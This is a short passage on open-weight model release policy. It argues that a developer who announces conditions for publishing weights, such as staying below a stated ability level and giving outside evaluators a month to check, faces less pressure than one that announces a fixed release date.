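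Announcing a publication date makes it harder to act on bad results, because customers and competitors will expect the weights on that day. A developer can reduce this pressure by announcing conditions instead. It might say that it will publish the weights only if the fine-tuned model stays below a stated level of ability and outside evaluators have had a month to check.
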